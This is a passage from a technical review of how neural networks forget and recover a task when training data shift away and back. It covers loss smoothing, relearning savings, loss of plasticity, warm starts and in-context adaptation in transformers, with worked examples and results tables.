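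They also tested networks along the straight line between the weights before and after each new task. For both versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed high along the line, even though it had dropped during training. This supports Hess and colleagues' view that a better route exists. For DQN and DDPG, performance fell along the line, so any route that kept it high would have to be curved.

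### Phasing in the new data

If the first steps on B do the damage, the obvious remedy is to introduce B gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start with the old objective and blend in the new one:

L = (1 − a)L_old + aL_new, with a = min(k/τ, 1)

where k counts the steps since the change and τ is the length of the transition. With τ = 1,000, the new data have a quarter of the weight after 250 steps and all of it after 1,000.

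This basic version eventually drops the old loss, so it is meant to improve learning of B rather than preserve a lasting memory of A. To reduce the stability gap, Patil and colleagues use a version that keeps replaying old examples throughout. If old examples are to end with a weight of 0.2, the weight of each new example rises from 0 to 0.8, then falls gradually to 0.2 once its task ends and it joins the store of old examples. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, they report that this substantially reduced the temporary drop compared with an abrupt switch.

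In the two-weight example, raising the weight of the new loss from 0 to 1 over 50 steps reduces the old loss's peak from 0.185 to 0.046, because y has time to follow x. But the new loss falls more slowly. After ten steps it is still 1.0, compared with 0.03 under an abrupt start.

Real networks may eventually learn the new task better, despite the slower start. Patil and colleagues trained a network on 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in a row, each with either the pixels or the labels rearranged. The basic version of loss smoothing raised accuracy on both the training and the test images. When the labels changed, the features just before the last layer changed much less than with an abrupt switch, so the network adapted mainly by changing its last layer. Stretching the transition over each entire task hurt performance badly. A penalty on changes to important weights, applied on the same schedule,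 was much less effective than basic loss smoothing, perhaps because the penalty approximates the old loss accurately only near the old weights.

They also found benefits in larger systems. When a vision transformer trained on ImageNet learned a new style of image, keeping the ImageNet loss for 5% to 25% of training preserved much of the ImageNet accuracy that the model lost with an abrupt switch. In reinforcement learning, smoothing improved the PPO algorithm on 15 of 18 control tasks and TD3 on 5 of 6, although the experimenters had to choose the moments of change.

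None of these experiments tests a return to A, where the basic method might be counterproductive. When A comes back, B becomes the old objective, and the method would keep training mainly on B for τ steps. If B lasts less than τ steps, the network never trains fully on it. Loss smoothing also requires old data, knowing when the data changes, and extra computation at the start of each phase.

### Why a forgotten skill can come back quickly

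A small change in the weights can ruin a network's outputs on A, and so raise its error, without moving the network far from a good solution. Reversing that change takes less training than finding the solution the first time. This faster relearning is called savings, and psychologists first measured it in people.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) showed how much of a forgotten set of facts can survive in a network. They trained a small network for 1,300 passes on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, until it produced the second pattern of each pair when given the first. They then trained it for 400 passes on only 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on only some of the original pairs.

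Early in retraining, the network improved almost as much on the pairs left out as on the pairs it was retrained on. This held even when retraining used only 10 of the 100 pairs. Since the pairs were random, retraining on some could not teach the network anything about the others, so the improvement must have come from knowledge of the old pairs still in the weights.

Hinton and Plaut use a network with two weights and one output to explain why relearning one input-output pair can help recover another. Each pair defines a line of weight values that give the right answer, and the two lines cross at the solution to both. New learning moves the weights away from the crossing in a random direction. Retraining on one pair then moves them a small step toward its line, which more often than not also brings them closer to the other line.

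The size of the effect depends on the angle between the two input patterns. Long random patterns of 0s and 1s are about 60° apart. If the damage is random, it pushes both outputs in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Correcting the first pair then improves the second by half as much as practising it directly, because cos 60° = 0.5. The rest of the time, correcting the first pair makes the second worse by the same amount. The average benefit is therefore (2/3 − 1/3) × 0.5, or a sixth of the benefit of direct practice, and each further practised pair adds to it. If the input values are centred on zero instead, long random patterns are nearly at right angles and the effect almost vanishes.

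Hinton and Plaut also suggested a way to restore A temporarily without losing B. Each connection has a slow weight that holds lasting knowledge and a fast weight that shrinks by 1% after every update, and the network uses their sum. When A returns, brief training on a few of its examples sets the fast weights to cancel the changes from training on B. The slow weights barely move, so the network recovers B as the fast weights decay, halving about every 69 updates. This would suit a brief return to A during a long period of B.

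### What survives in language models

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a network keeps what it needs to recover. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three soon fell from about half of the expansions in the models' own output to nearly zero.

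Internally, the models still treated a deleted expansion as equivalent to the permitted ones. If a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a sequence, they could use it to predict what came next almost as well as theoretically possible. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η. Changing the output takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, as expected when the steps all point roughly the same way. Losing the internal representation takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise in the updates, which makes the weights wander at random. After t random steps of size η, the typical distance from the start is η√t, so reaching a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of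 steps needed to change the output but quadruples the number needed to lose the representation. Pulling the weights toward their original values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation.

These results suggest that a short period of training on B at a low learning rate should leave most of A recoverable, while a very long one may not. However, the restricted grammar contained nothing new to learn, and training on a B that requires new features could overwrite old ones sooner. Luo and colleagues did find a similar separation in a transformer that had learned two languages and then trained on only one.

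An experiment on a larger model shows that a skill can survive even when the behavior disappears completely. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), a language model learned to carry out set procedures in response to requests, then trained on a different task. Afterwards, it failed all 408 test requests from the earlier task. When the experimenters added the name of the required procedure to each request, the model completed 69.85% of them correctly, with no further training. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the procedures, got none fully right with the same help. The names therefore did not supply the skill, although they revealed part of the answer.

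This result is about access rather than savings, because the weights did not change during the recovery. Measuring savings requires counting training steps, preferably in comparison with a network that never learned the skill. *Lost but not erased* (2026) does this with speech models that learned one language and then moved to another. The experimenters retrained the models on the first language and counted the steps needed to reach a set accuracy. To find where the advantage was stored, they also swapped groups of layers between these models and counterparts, then repeated the retraining.

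For large language models, direct measurements of relearning speed are still much rarer than evidence that old skills survive. Such measurements would also have to account for any general decline in the model's ability to learn during training on B, which could cancel the advantage.

### Recovery before the old data return

In all the cases so far, the network recovers A by training on A's data or by receiving a prompt. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found an exception. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. They repeated the whole sequence until the model had gone through it five times. No two articles appeared in the same context.

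On the first pass, the loss on article 1 rose steadily as the model trained on the others. On the second pass, the loss rose until about article 60 and then began to fall. By the time article 1 came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten, without having seen the article in between. When the experimenters shuffled the other 99 articles on every pass, the loss on article 1 kept rising until that article came up again.

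Yang and colleagues measured the effect as the share of forgetting that disappears before the article returns. If the loss is 0.5 just after training on an article, climbs to 2.5, and then drops to 1.5 before the model trains on that article again, the recovery is 50%. This share rose sharply between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models showed stronger recovery. Large enough untrained models also showed the effect, though more weakly. Versions of the 1-billion-parameter design showed it clearly only with internal vectors of at least 512 numbers and at least 8 layers.

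A fixed order also lowered the loss on each article just before the model trained on it, which is the loss that matters to a system in use. The table gives this loss, averaged over the second to fifth passes.

| Parameters | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The benefit was larger for the three bigger models than for the smallest, but it did not grow steadily with size.

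The proposed explanation is that the model comes to represent neighboring articles in similar ways. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model in which each article has a position that changes slowly, and a single fast-changing vector w moves to fit whichever article is current. In the simplest version, training on an article does two things:

1. It moves the article's position slightly toward w, which is still at the previous article's position.
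2. It moves w to the article's new position.

Each article's position therefore drifts toward that of the article before it. Over many passes, the positions form a ring in the order of the sequence. As w moves around the ring, it leaves article 1 and then approaches it from the other side, so the loss on article 1 falls before that article comes up again.

This also explains why the order must be fixed. If the order changes on every pass, each article drifts toward a different neighbor each time, and no ring forms. In the full-sized model, a plot of the last layer's weights traced a similar loop once per pass.

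The evidence points to similarity rather than prediction as the cause of the "anticipatory" effect. Training on one article helped nearly as much with an earlier article as with a later one, whereas prediction would help mainly with later ones. The toy model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models, or why it peaks within two or three passes in them but keeps growing for many passes in the toy model itself.

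A single A-B-A stream should not produce this effect, because the network has had no chance to learn a repeating order. The effect is more plausible in a network trained on camera images through the daily cycle of night, dawn, day and dusk, where training at dawn might begin to restore performance on daylight images. But those images would be new each day, while Yang and colleagues repeated the same articles. When they hid random words or shifted the passage slightly at each repetition, the recovery was weaker but still clear.

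## Changes that outlast the return: lost ability to learn

Further training on A repairs forgetting, but sometimes a network that has trained on B levels off at a higher error on A than it would have reached without B. Researchers can detect this by training a second network only on A, giving both networks the same amount of training on A, and comparing their final errors. For example, if the first network's error on A jumps to 40% after B and then returns to the second network's 5%, the first network had only forgotten. If its error instead levels off at 8%, it has a lasting deficit of 3 percentage points.

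One possible cause of lasting changes is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. The network may become unable to fit its training data, or it may fit the data but do worse on new examples. This can happen even when every training label is correct, unlike the collapse of a classifier that learns without labels.

Restoring all the weights from a copy saved before B removes a lasting deficit, so the deficit matters most when no such copy exists or the network has to keep what it learned during B.

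### Blurred images early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They later switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, or passes through the data. A comparison network trained only on sharp images, also for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than the comparison network's, at worst three times as high.

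In that experiment, the network saw no sharp images before the blur. A second experiment followed the A-B-A pattern, inserting 40 epochs of blur into training on sharp images. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and had little or no effect when it began later. This suggests that a network that already performs well on A can go through a fairly long B without lasting harm.

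The learning rate may explain part of this resilience. It fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was about 5% of its starting value and late blur could hardly change the weights. A low rate also makes it harder to recover from early blur. But when Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant, early blur still caused lasting damage, and the vulnerable period was longer. A network that keeps learning at a high rate may therefore be less resilient than the late-blur result suggests.

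The kind of distortion also mattered. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels left almost no deficit. Permuted labels directly contradict the original ones, but adapting to them requires changes only in the last layer. Replacing the images with random noise did some harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues argue that noise contains no information about real images, whereas blurred images contain enough for the network to learn, wrongly, that fine detail does not exist.

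The network's first layer supports this explanation. After training on sharp images, many of its filters responded to fine detail. After a long period of blur, the filters responded only to smooth patterns, and later training on sharp images did not produce filters for fine detail.

Achille and colleagues also measured Fisher information, which reflects how much small changes in the weights alter the network's predictions. It rose early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blur followed nearly the same curve. In a normally trained network, most of this information was in the middle layers. Blur that lasted until epoch 100 shifted it to the higher layers, where it stayed after the blur ended.

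The term "critical period" comes from animal development, where kittens deprived of sight in one eye early in life can lose acuity permanently. In neural networks, the effect also appeared with other architectures, with handwritten digits, and with the Adam optimizer. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the work to networks with two input pathways, only one of which received blurred images. These results concern networks that are still learning their basic features, so they are weaker evidence about how a trained network responds to a few hours of foggy images.

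### Starting from an earlier network's weights

A network can develop a lasting deficit without a shift in its input distribution. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a dataset at random into two halves, so both came from the same distribution. They gave one network a warm start, training it on the first half until it stopped improving and then on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from random weights.

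| Held-out accuracy (%) | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The deep networks fitted their training data equally well from either start, but the warm-started ones were less accurate on new images. Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, was barely affected.

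Ash and Adams present their result as a more general form of the critical-period effect. It shows that a deficit can arise without blur, but the deficits differ greatly in size. On CIFAR-10 with Adam, the warm start raised the error by about a sixth, from 22.0% to 25.6%, while long blur as much as tripled it. Differences in training method may explain some of this gap, but the content of the early data probably matters too.

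A few epochs on half the data caused a deficit, whereas networks tolerated dozens of epochs of blur. The learning rate may explain the difference. Ash and Adams mostly used a rate of 0.001, while the blur experiments started at 0.05. Some settings of the learning rate and batch size closed the warm-start gap, but training then took as long as it did from random weights. The final weights bore little resemblance to those learned on half the data, so the network had largely discarded its earlier learning.

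Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, called shrink and perturb. Before training on the enlarged dataset, they changed each weight θ to

θ ← λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the noise as a scaled-down set of fresh random weights. In a simple network with L layers and no offsets, shrinking every weight by λ multiplies the class scores by λᴸ. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, the scores fall to 22% of their former size. Their order stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence.

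Old examples normally produce much smaller gradients than new ones. Shrinking the weights lowers the network's confidence, which raises the loss on old examples and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. With λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of one trained from random weights and trained much faster.

Ash and Adams trained without random alterations of the training images or a falling learning rate, so weak training might have caused the gap. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used both in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network on five classes from CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time and trained on all the data so far. Up to about 40 classes, this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. It then fell behind, and its accuracy was 5% lower with all 100 classes. Warm starts can therefore reduce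 accuracy under standard training too, although the first few helped in this test.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

To study the decline over longer periods, Dohare and colleagues built a sequence of tasks from ImageNet. In each task, the network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, by training on 1,200 labelled images 250 times. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks had to come from changes in the network.

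On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% accuracy. After 2,000 tasks, their accuracy was near or below that of a linear classifier at every learning rate shown. Accuracy often rose over the first tasks before it fell.

The experimenters also helped the network by resetting its last layer at each change of task. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) removed that reset from its own 2,000-task version to make the comparison between methods fairer. In another test by Dohare and colleagues, each task rearranged the pixels of handwritten digits in a new random way. The network received no signal when the task changed, and its ability to learn still declined over 800 tasks.

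### What changes inside the network

The first and last tasks differ only in the network's starting weights. Researchers have proposed several ways trained weights could be a worse starting point than random ones.

Some units become inactive. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it outputs zero for every training example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so they stop changing. In the digit experiment, up to 25% of units were inactive after 800 tasks with plain gradient descent at one learning rate. With Adam, the share rose early to about 60%. In an A-B-A stream, however, a unit that is inactive throughout B may respond again when A returns, so the loss is permanent only if the unit is inactive on A as well.

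The weights also tend to grow, so a step of the same size changes them by a smaller fraction. Dohare and colleagues suggest that large weights also make the loss harder to minimize by making it much steeper in some directions than in others.

Uneven curvature in the loss slows gradient descent because the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The learning rate must stay below 2/100, or steps in the first direction will overshoot by more each time. Each step then removes less than 2% of the remaining distance in the second direction, so halving that distance takes at least 35 steps. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that the methods that best preserved plasticity also kept the largest curvature relatively low.

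Finally, the units in a layer may become redundant. Dohare and colleagues measured this by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent features that a layer produces. It is calculated from the layer's singular values σₖ, which give the strength of each independent pattern in its outputs:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total strength and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A few features may be enough for the current task but a poor basis for learning the next one.

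Effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity, but the drop is unlikely to be the main cause. In the digit experiment, shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity even though it produced a lower effective rank than ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without much change in inactive units, weight size or effective rank, so some other cause must be involved.

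### Replacing units that contribute little

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which replaces a few units with new random ones while ordinary training continues:

1. For each unit, it keeps a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. This estimates how much the unit contributes to the next layer.
2. At intervals, it picks the unit with the lowest average, skipping recently replaced ones.
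3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the output until training gives it one.

In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, about one unit is replaced every 200 steps. This slow replacement was enough to prevent the decline on the ImageNet tasks and eliminate the 5% deficit on CIFAR-100. A penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, as did shrink and perturb.

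On an A-B-A stream, the remedy may have a drawback that these tests did not measure. A unit that matters for A may contribute little during B and so become a candidate for replacement. At the rate above, 10,000 steps on B would replace about 50 of the 512 units. If most of those mattered for A, the network would keep its ability to learn but would have more to relearn when A returned.

### Whether abrupt change is to blame

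Liu and Mou argue that loss of plasticity is an artifact of abrupt task changes. They point out that most experiments switch between unrelated tasks without warning, but they expect real conditions to change gradually. For example, the word "sick" came to express approval while people still used it to mean "ill". They argue that an abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor local minimum of the new loss, while a gradual change lets the weights follow a good minimum as it moves.

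In Liu and Mou's simplest experiment, a network memorized random labels for 5,120 handwritten digits, then repeatedly memorized new random labels for the same digits. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 sets of labels. To make the changes gradual, Liu and Mou first blended the old labels into equal probabilities for all classes, then blended those into the new labels. In a second experiment, a language model learned a series of letter codes, and they made each change gradual by replacing a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

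They also varied the size of the steps between tasks. With a single jump, performance dropped markedly after about 20 digit tasks or 12 codes. Two steps helped somewhat, and 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect.

Smaller steps seem to matter in themselves. Halfway through each change of labels, the network trains on equal probabilities for every class, which might help by erasing the old answers. But the two-step version also includes that stage, and it worked much less well than the 50-step version.

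However, abrupt changes were not always harmful. With a penalty on large weights, a ResNet-18 kept nearly perfect training accuracy when the labels changed abruptly on two larger image datasets. When each change rearranged the pixels of handwritten characters but kept the labels, an ordinary network lost only about 10% in test accuracy across 100 abrupt changes.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a minimum through many small changes. Their theorem assumes that each new loss is the previous one with its weight space slightly stretched, squeezed or turned:

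fₜ(θ) = fₜ₋₁(Wₜθ)

where Wₜ is a matrix close to the identity. It also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the minimum and that training nearly reaches that minimum before the next change. Suppose the bowl has a radius of 1, the minimum is 10 units from the origin, and training gets within about half a unit of it. Each change may then stretch or squeeze the space by only about 5%.

Each loss is a reshaped copy of the last, with exactly the same minimum value, so the theorem assumes that a good solution always exists nearby. This may be false for unrelated tasks. The theorem proves that sufficiently small changes of this kind need not cause harm, but it doesn't prove that abrupt changes do.

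Two of Dohare and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest that the problem is not purely an artifact. In one, the inputs changed one bit at a time, yet the error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tested. That network had only five hidden units, so the result may not apply to large networks. In the other, an ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. The task never changed, though the robot's own behavior changed the data it learned from. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

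Patil and colleagues criticize Liu and Mou for relying on techniques that suit particular kinds of data. They do not dispute that smoother transitions help, and their own loss-smoothing method also makes transitions gradual.

### An abrupt return to familiar data

Liu and Mou's theorem does not apply to an A-B-A stream, because both changes in the stream are abrupt. If the change to B were gradual and then exactly reversed, the theorem would imply that the network returns to its original minimum.

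Their experiments don't settle the question either, because every task was new. A network that returns to A may still have features useful for it and may relearn it quickly. The damage in their tests also became clear only after a dozen or more changes, and Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks. Given this and the finding that late blur did no harm, a large lasting deficit is unlikely after one return if the network had already learned A well.

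Repeated returns are harder to judge. A camera that runs day and night goes through 730 changes a year, so it would reach 2,000 in under three years. But the same two conditions keep recurring, so the network may need to learn few new features after the first cycle. The network described earlier that alternated between clear weather and rain showed no decline over four clear segments, but four is far too few to rule out a slow loss.

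Making the return gradual would have the same drawbacks as loss smoothing. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning tests in which conditions drift smoothly, including some that repeat periodically. These tests would separate the effect of abruptness from the effect of novelty if they also included a comparison network that never left A and abrupt switches between the same conditions.

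## Adapting within the context while the weights stay fixed

A network with frozen weights can still adapt if its input includes recent examples together with their answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. A language model does this when it follows a few worked examples in its prompt to handle the next case. Because the weights stay fixed, only the context carries over when the inputs switch back from B to A. Errors after the return depend on which old examples remain in the context and how strongly they affect the network's predictions.

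### How examples can act like training

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different positions in the input through a step called attention. The current position has a query vector q, and each earlier position has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output. In the simplest version, linear attention, the output is

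o = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

Suppose each example is an input xᵢ with a numerical answer yᵢ. If the keys are the inputs, the values are the answers and the query is a new input x, the output is

Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) = (Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x

The sum in brackets works like a set of weights fitted to the examples, and it equals what one step of gradient descent on squared error would produce, starting from zero with a learning rate of 1. The network therefore carries out a training step as part of its ordinary calculation. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) recount in *Learning to Adapt* that earlier researchers designed attention weights that do this for linear problems, and found that ordinary training produces similar ones.

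The same sum explains the aftereffect. Let the correct rule be y = x in A and y = −x in B, with similar inputs in both. If a share s of the total weight falls on examples from B, the fitted slope is 1 − 2s. Just after the inputs return to A from a long stretch of B, s is close to 1, so the network's predictions have the wrong sign. When s has fallen to 1/2, the network predicts zero for every input.

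### A window, a decaying state and selective attention

A fixed window keeps the last M examples and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Once B has filled the window, no examples from the first period of A remain, so when A returns, the network has to learn it again from new examples. After k of these, B's share of the window is (M − k)/M, which reaches zero when k = M.

A decaying state never drops an example outright. Gated linear attention, the mechanism that Qin and colleagues analyze, stores everything in one matrix S and shrinks it slightly at each step:

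Sᵢ = λSᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ, with output oᵢ = Sᵢqᵢ

where λ is between 0 and 1. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

Sₙ = Σ λⁿ⁻ⁱ vᵢkᵢᵀ

so an example that arrived k steps ago has weight λᵏ. This is the same pattern as in batch normalization's running averages, with 1 − λ as the update rate. After a long B, B's share falls to s once the network has seen

k = ln s / ln λ

examples of A. To get below 5% takes 29 examples at λ = 0.9 and 299 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, which is plain linear attention, old examples never fade and new ones can only dilute them. If the network has seen 100 examples of A and then 100 of B, it needs 1,800 more of A to bring B's share down to 5%.

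A small λ shortens recovery but leaves the network with few examples to average, so its predictions are noisier. Qin and colleagues prove that gated attention has lower error than plain linear attention when the correct rule drifts a little at every step. Their analysis does not cover abrupt shifts and uses a single fixed λ. The original design computes λ from each input, so a network could in principle lower it sharply when the rule changes. One step at λ = 0.05 forgets about as much as 29 steps at 0.9. Recurrent networks with similar gates could do the same. In both cases, erasing B would also erase whatever remained of the first A.

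Standard attention weights each example in proportion to exp(q · kᵢ), so it can favour some examples over others regardless of age. Suppose the context holds 100 examples of A followed by 900 of B, and the keys distinguish the two conditions well enough that examples of A score 5 points higher when A returns. Each example of A then has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an example of B, and together they have 94% of the total, so the network can use what it saw before the shift without relearning it.

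| Memory | New examples of A until B's share is below 5% | Examples from the first A |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 100 examples | 96 | Gone once B has lasted 100 examples |
| Decaying state, λ = 0.99 | 299 | Almost no weight after a long B |
| Selective attention | Possibly none, if the input shows that A is back | Usable as long as they stay in the context |

To attend selectively, a model needs some sign of which conditions hold. Under covariate shift, the new input may be enough, since fog, for example, is visible in an image. Under concept shift, only recent answers can reveal the change. A longer context is therefore not always better. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that it supplies more evidence, including more that no longer applies. The survey calls it "context inertia" when a long history outweighs new evidence. Summarizing the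 history saves space but may omit the evidence that conditions changed.

### How well a transformer can detect a change

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with the best possible predictors on a problem with one abrupt change. Each sequence had 30 examples, each an input with a numerical answer. One linear rule produced the first answers, and an unrelated one replaced it at a random point between the 10th and 20th examples. The researchers trained small transformers on many such sequences, then tested them on 5,000 in which the change came after the 12th example.

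If the time of the change is unknown, the best strategy under squared error is to consider every possible time and average the resulting predictions:

ŷ = Σ αₖmₖ

Here mₖ is the prediction from only the examples after position k, and αₖ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change happened there. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. Their construction works as follows:

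1. An attention layer averages the products xxᵀ, xy and y² over all examples so far. The next layer multiplies by the number of examples to get running totals.
2. For each candidate k, an attention head looks up the totals as they stood at position k. Subtracting these from the latest totals leaves the totals for the examples after k.
3. The remaining layers fit a rule to each set of totals, calculate how well each candidate explains the data and average the predictions.

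Subtracting the total at position k from the current total removes the influence of the examples up to k, even though they are still in the context. If the total of xy is 40 now and was 25 at position k, the examples since then contributed 15. The construction needs one attention head per candidate change point, or only one head if the change point is known.

In the experiments, error jumped at the change in every version of the transformer. The version given the time of the change in advance did no worse than a transformer starting with no examples. The others still applied the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times as large. A version told of the change one step late caught up immediately, while versions that were never told needed several more examples. These versions also did slightly worse before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already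 happened.

The transformer with access only to the range of possible change times closely matched the optimal average, and the one with access to the exact time matched a regression fitted only to the relevant examples. Some error after an unannounced change is therefore unavoidable, and a delay of a few examples in adapting does not by itself indicate a poor learner.

Dudley and colleagues did not test a return to the first rule. Their construction would treat a return as a new rule and ignore the examples from the first period of A. It could in principle be extended to use them, because subtracting B's totals from the overall totals leaves the totals for both periods of A. But 30 examples allow 29 places for one change and 406 for a pair of changes, so the network would have to compare many more candidates. One experiment suggests that training can teach a network to reuse old examples.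 When the second rule was nearly the negative of the first, a transformer given the time of the change used the earlier examples to predict the new answers about as well as the best method could.

Theory for repeated changes also relies on forgetting. In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) study a transformer that repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards change. They prove that a suitably trained transformer's total loss, compared with always choosing the best action, can be on the order of √(JT), where T is the number of choices and J is the number of periods separated by changes. The transformer achieves this by discarding outdated data and starting again. An A-B-A stream has J = 3, so its bound is the same as for three unrelated periods.

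### The revisit test

In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when old conditions return. They used TabPFN, a frozen transformer that predicts the class of a table row from labelled rows in its context. Each data stream cycled through three or four "concepts", each with its own rule for assigning classes, and stayed on each concept for 2,000 rows at a time. TabPFN predicted the classes of 100 rows at a time and received the correct labels before the next batch.

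The table shows accuracy over the first five batches after a concept returned, on streams from three standard generators.

| Context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The last 1,000 labelled rows (first in, first out) | 0.17 to 0.51 |
| Emptied when a detector signals a change | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Past rows of the returning concept | at least 0.99 |

The first-in-first-out window did badly because it still held mostly rows from the previous concept. By the fifth batch, it contained 400 rows from the returning concept and 600 from the previous one. Wu and colleagues show that, in an idealized case with two noise-free rules and the same inputs, a model given a mixed context predicts according to the rule that generated most of the rows. With this window, the model would then follow the old rule for all five batches and be right only where the two rules agree.

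Emptying the context worked much better because the network can learn these concepts from about 200 rows, or two batches. A reset can help with every batch except the first, when no labels from the returning concept have arrived. If the first batch scored between 0.17 and 0.51 and the next four were perfect, the average would be between 0.83 and 0.90, close to the measured range.

The 0.99 score comes from an ideal case in which the experimenters told the system which concept had returned and when. A system that has to recognize the concept from its labels would also lose most of the first batch, so storing old rows could hardly beat a reset here. The test shows that a recency window forgets, but it doesn't establish that the forgetting does much harm.

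How much accuracy is lost by relearning instead of using stored rows depends on how long relearning takes. In Wu and colleagues' other tests, the network needed 50 rows to learn the simplest concepts and more than 1,000 to learn the hardest. Suppose stored rows give 90% accuracy, and relearning gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% after one, two, three and four batches. The differences add up to 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 percentage points per visit, which averages 12 points per batch over a visit of five batches but only 3 over a visit of twenty.

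Wu and colleagues' own system, MICE, keeps sets of rows from earlier periods, much as a library keeps saved weights. It makes a prediction from each set and weights the predictions by

exp(−10 × loss on the last labelled batch)

A set whose loss is 0.5 lower than another's gets 148 times as much weight. On artificial streams, MICE beat resets by up to 8.5 points, with the largest gain when the concepts were hardest and the visits shortest. But each stored set must come mostly from one concept. When segments were fixed at 500 rows, moving the boundaries between concepts 200 rows into the segments turned an average gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 3.7. A version that cuts the segments at detected changes largely avoided this problem.

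The advantage was much smaller on 29 streams of real data, where MICE averaged 83.8% accuracy, the 1,000-row window 83.3% and resets 81.5%. The losses of the best two sets of rows typically differed by only about 0.01, which gives the better set 1.1 times the weight of the other. A plain window of 3,000 rows was more accurate than the fixed-segment version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams, although MICE had the higher average because it did far better on a few streams that changed sharply. Real data may rarely return to an earlier distribution as cleanly as an artificial A-B-A stream does.

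### Working out which conditions hold

Choosing among stored sets by their recent losses is a form of context inference, which means working out which known set of conditions now holds and using what was learned for it. Models of human movement use the same idea. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, under which each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by

P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

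Suppose a network has learned the rules for both A and B and assigns probability 1 to B having held through the previous step. The probability of a switch at any step is 0.01, so the odds that A has returned start at 1 to 99. If each observation is four times as likely under A as under B, those odds are 4ⁿ to 99 after n observations.

| Observations since the return | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
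|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

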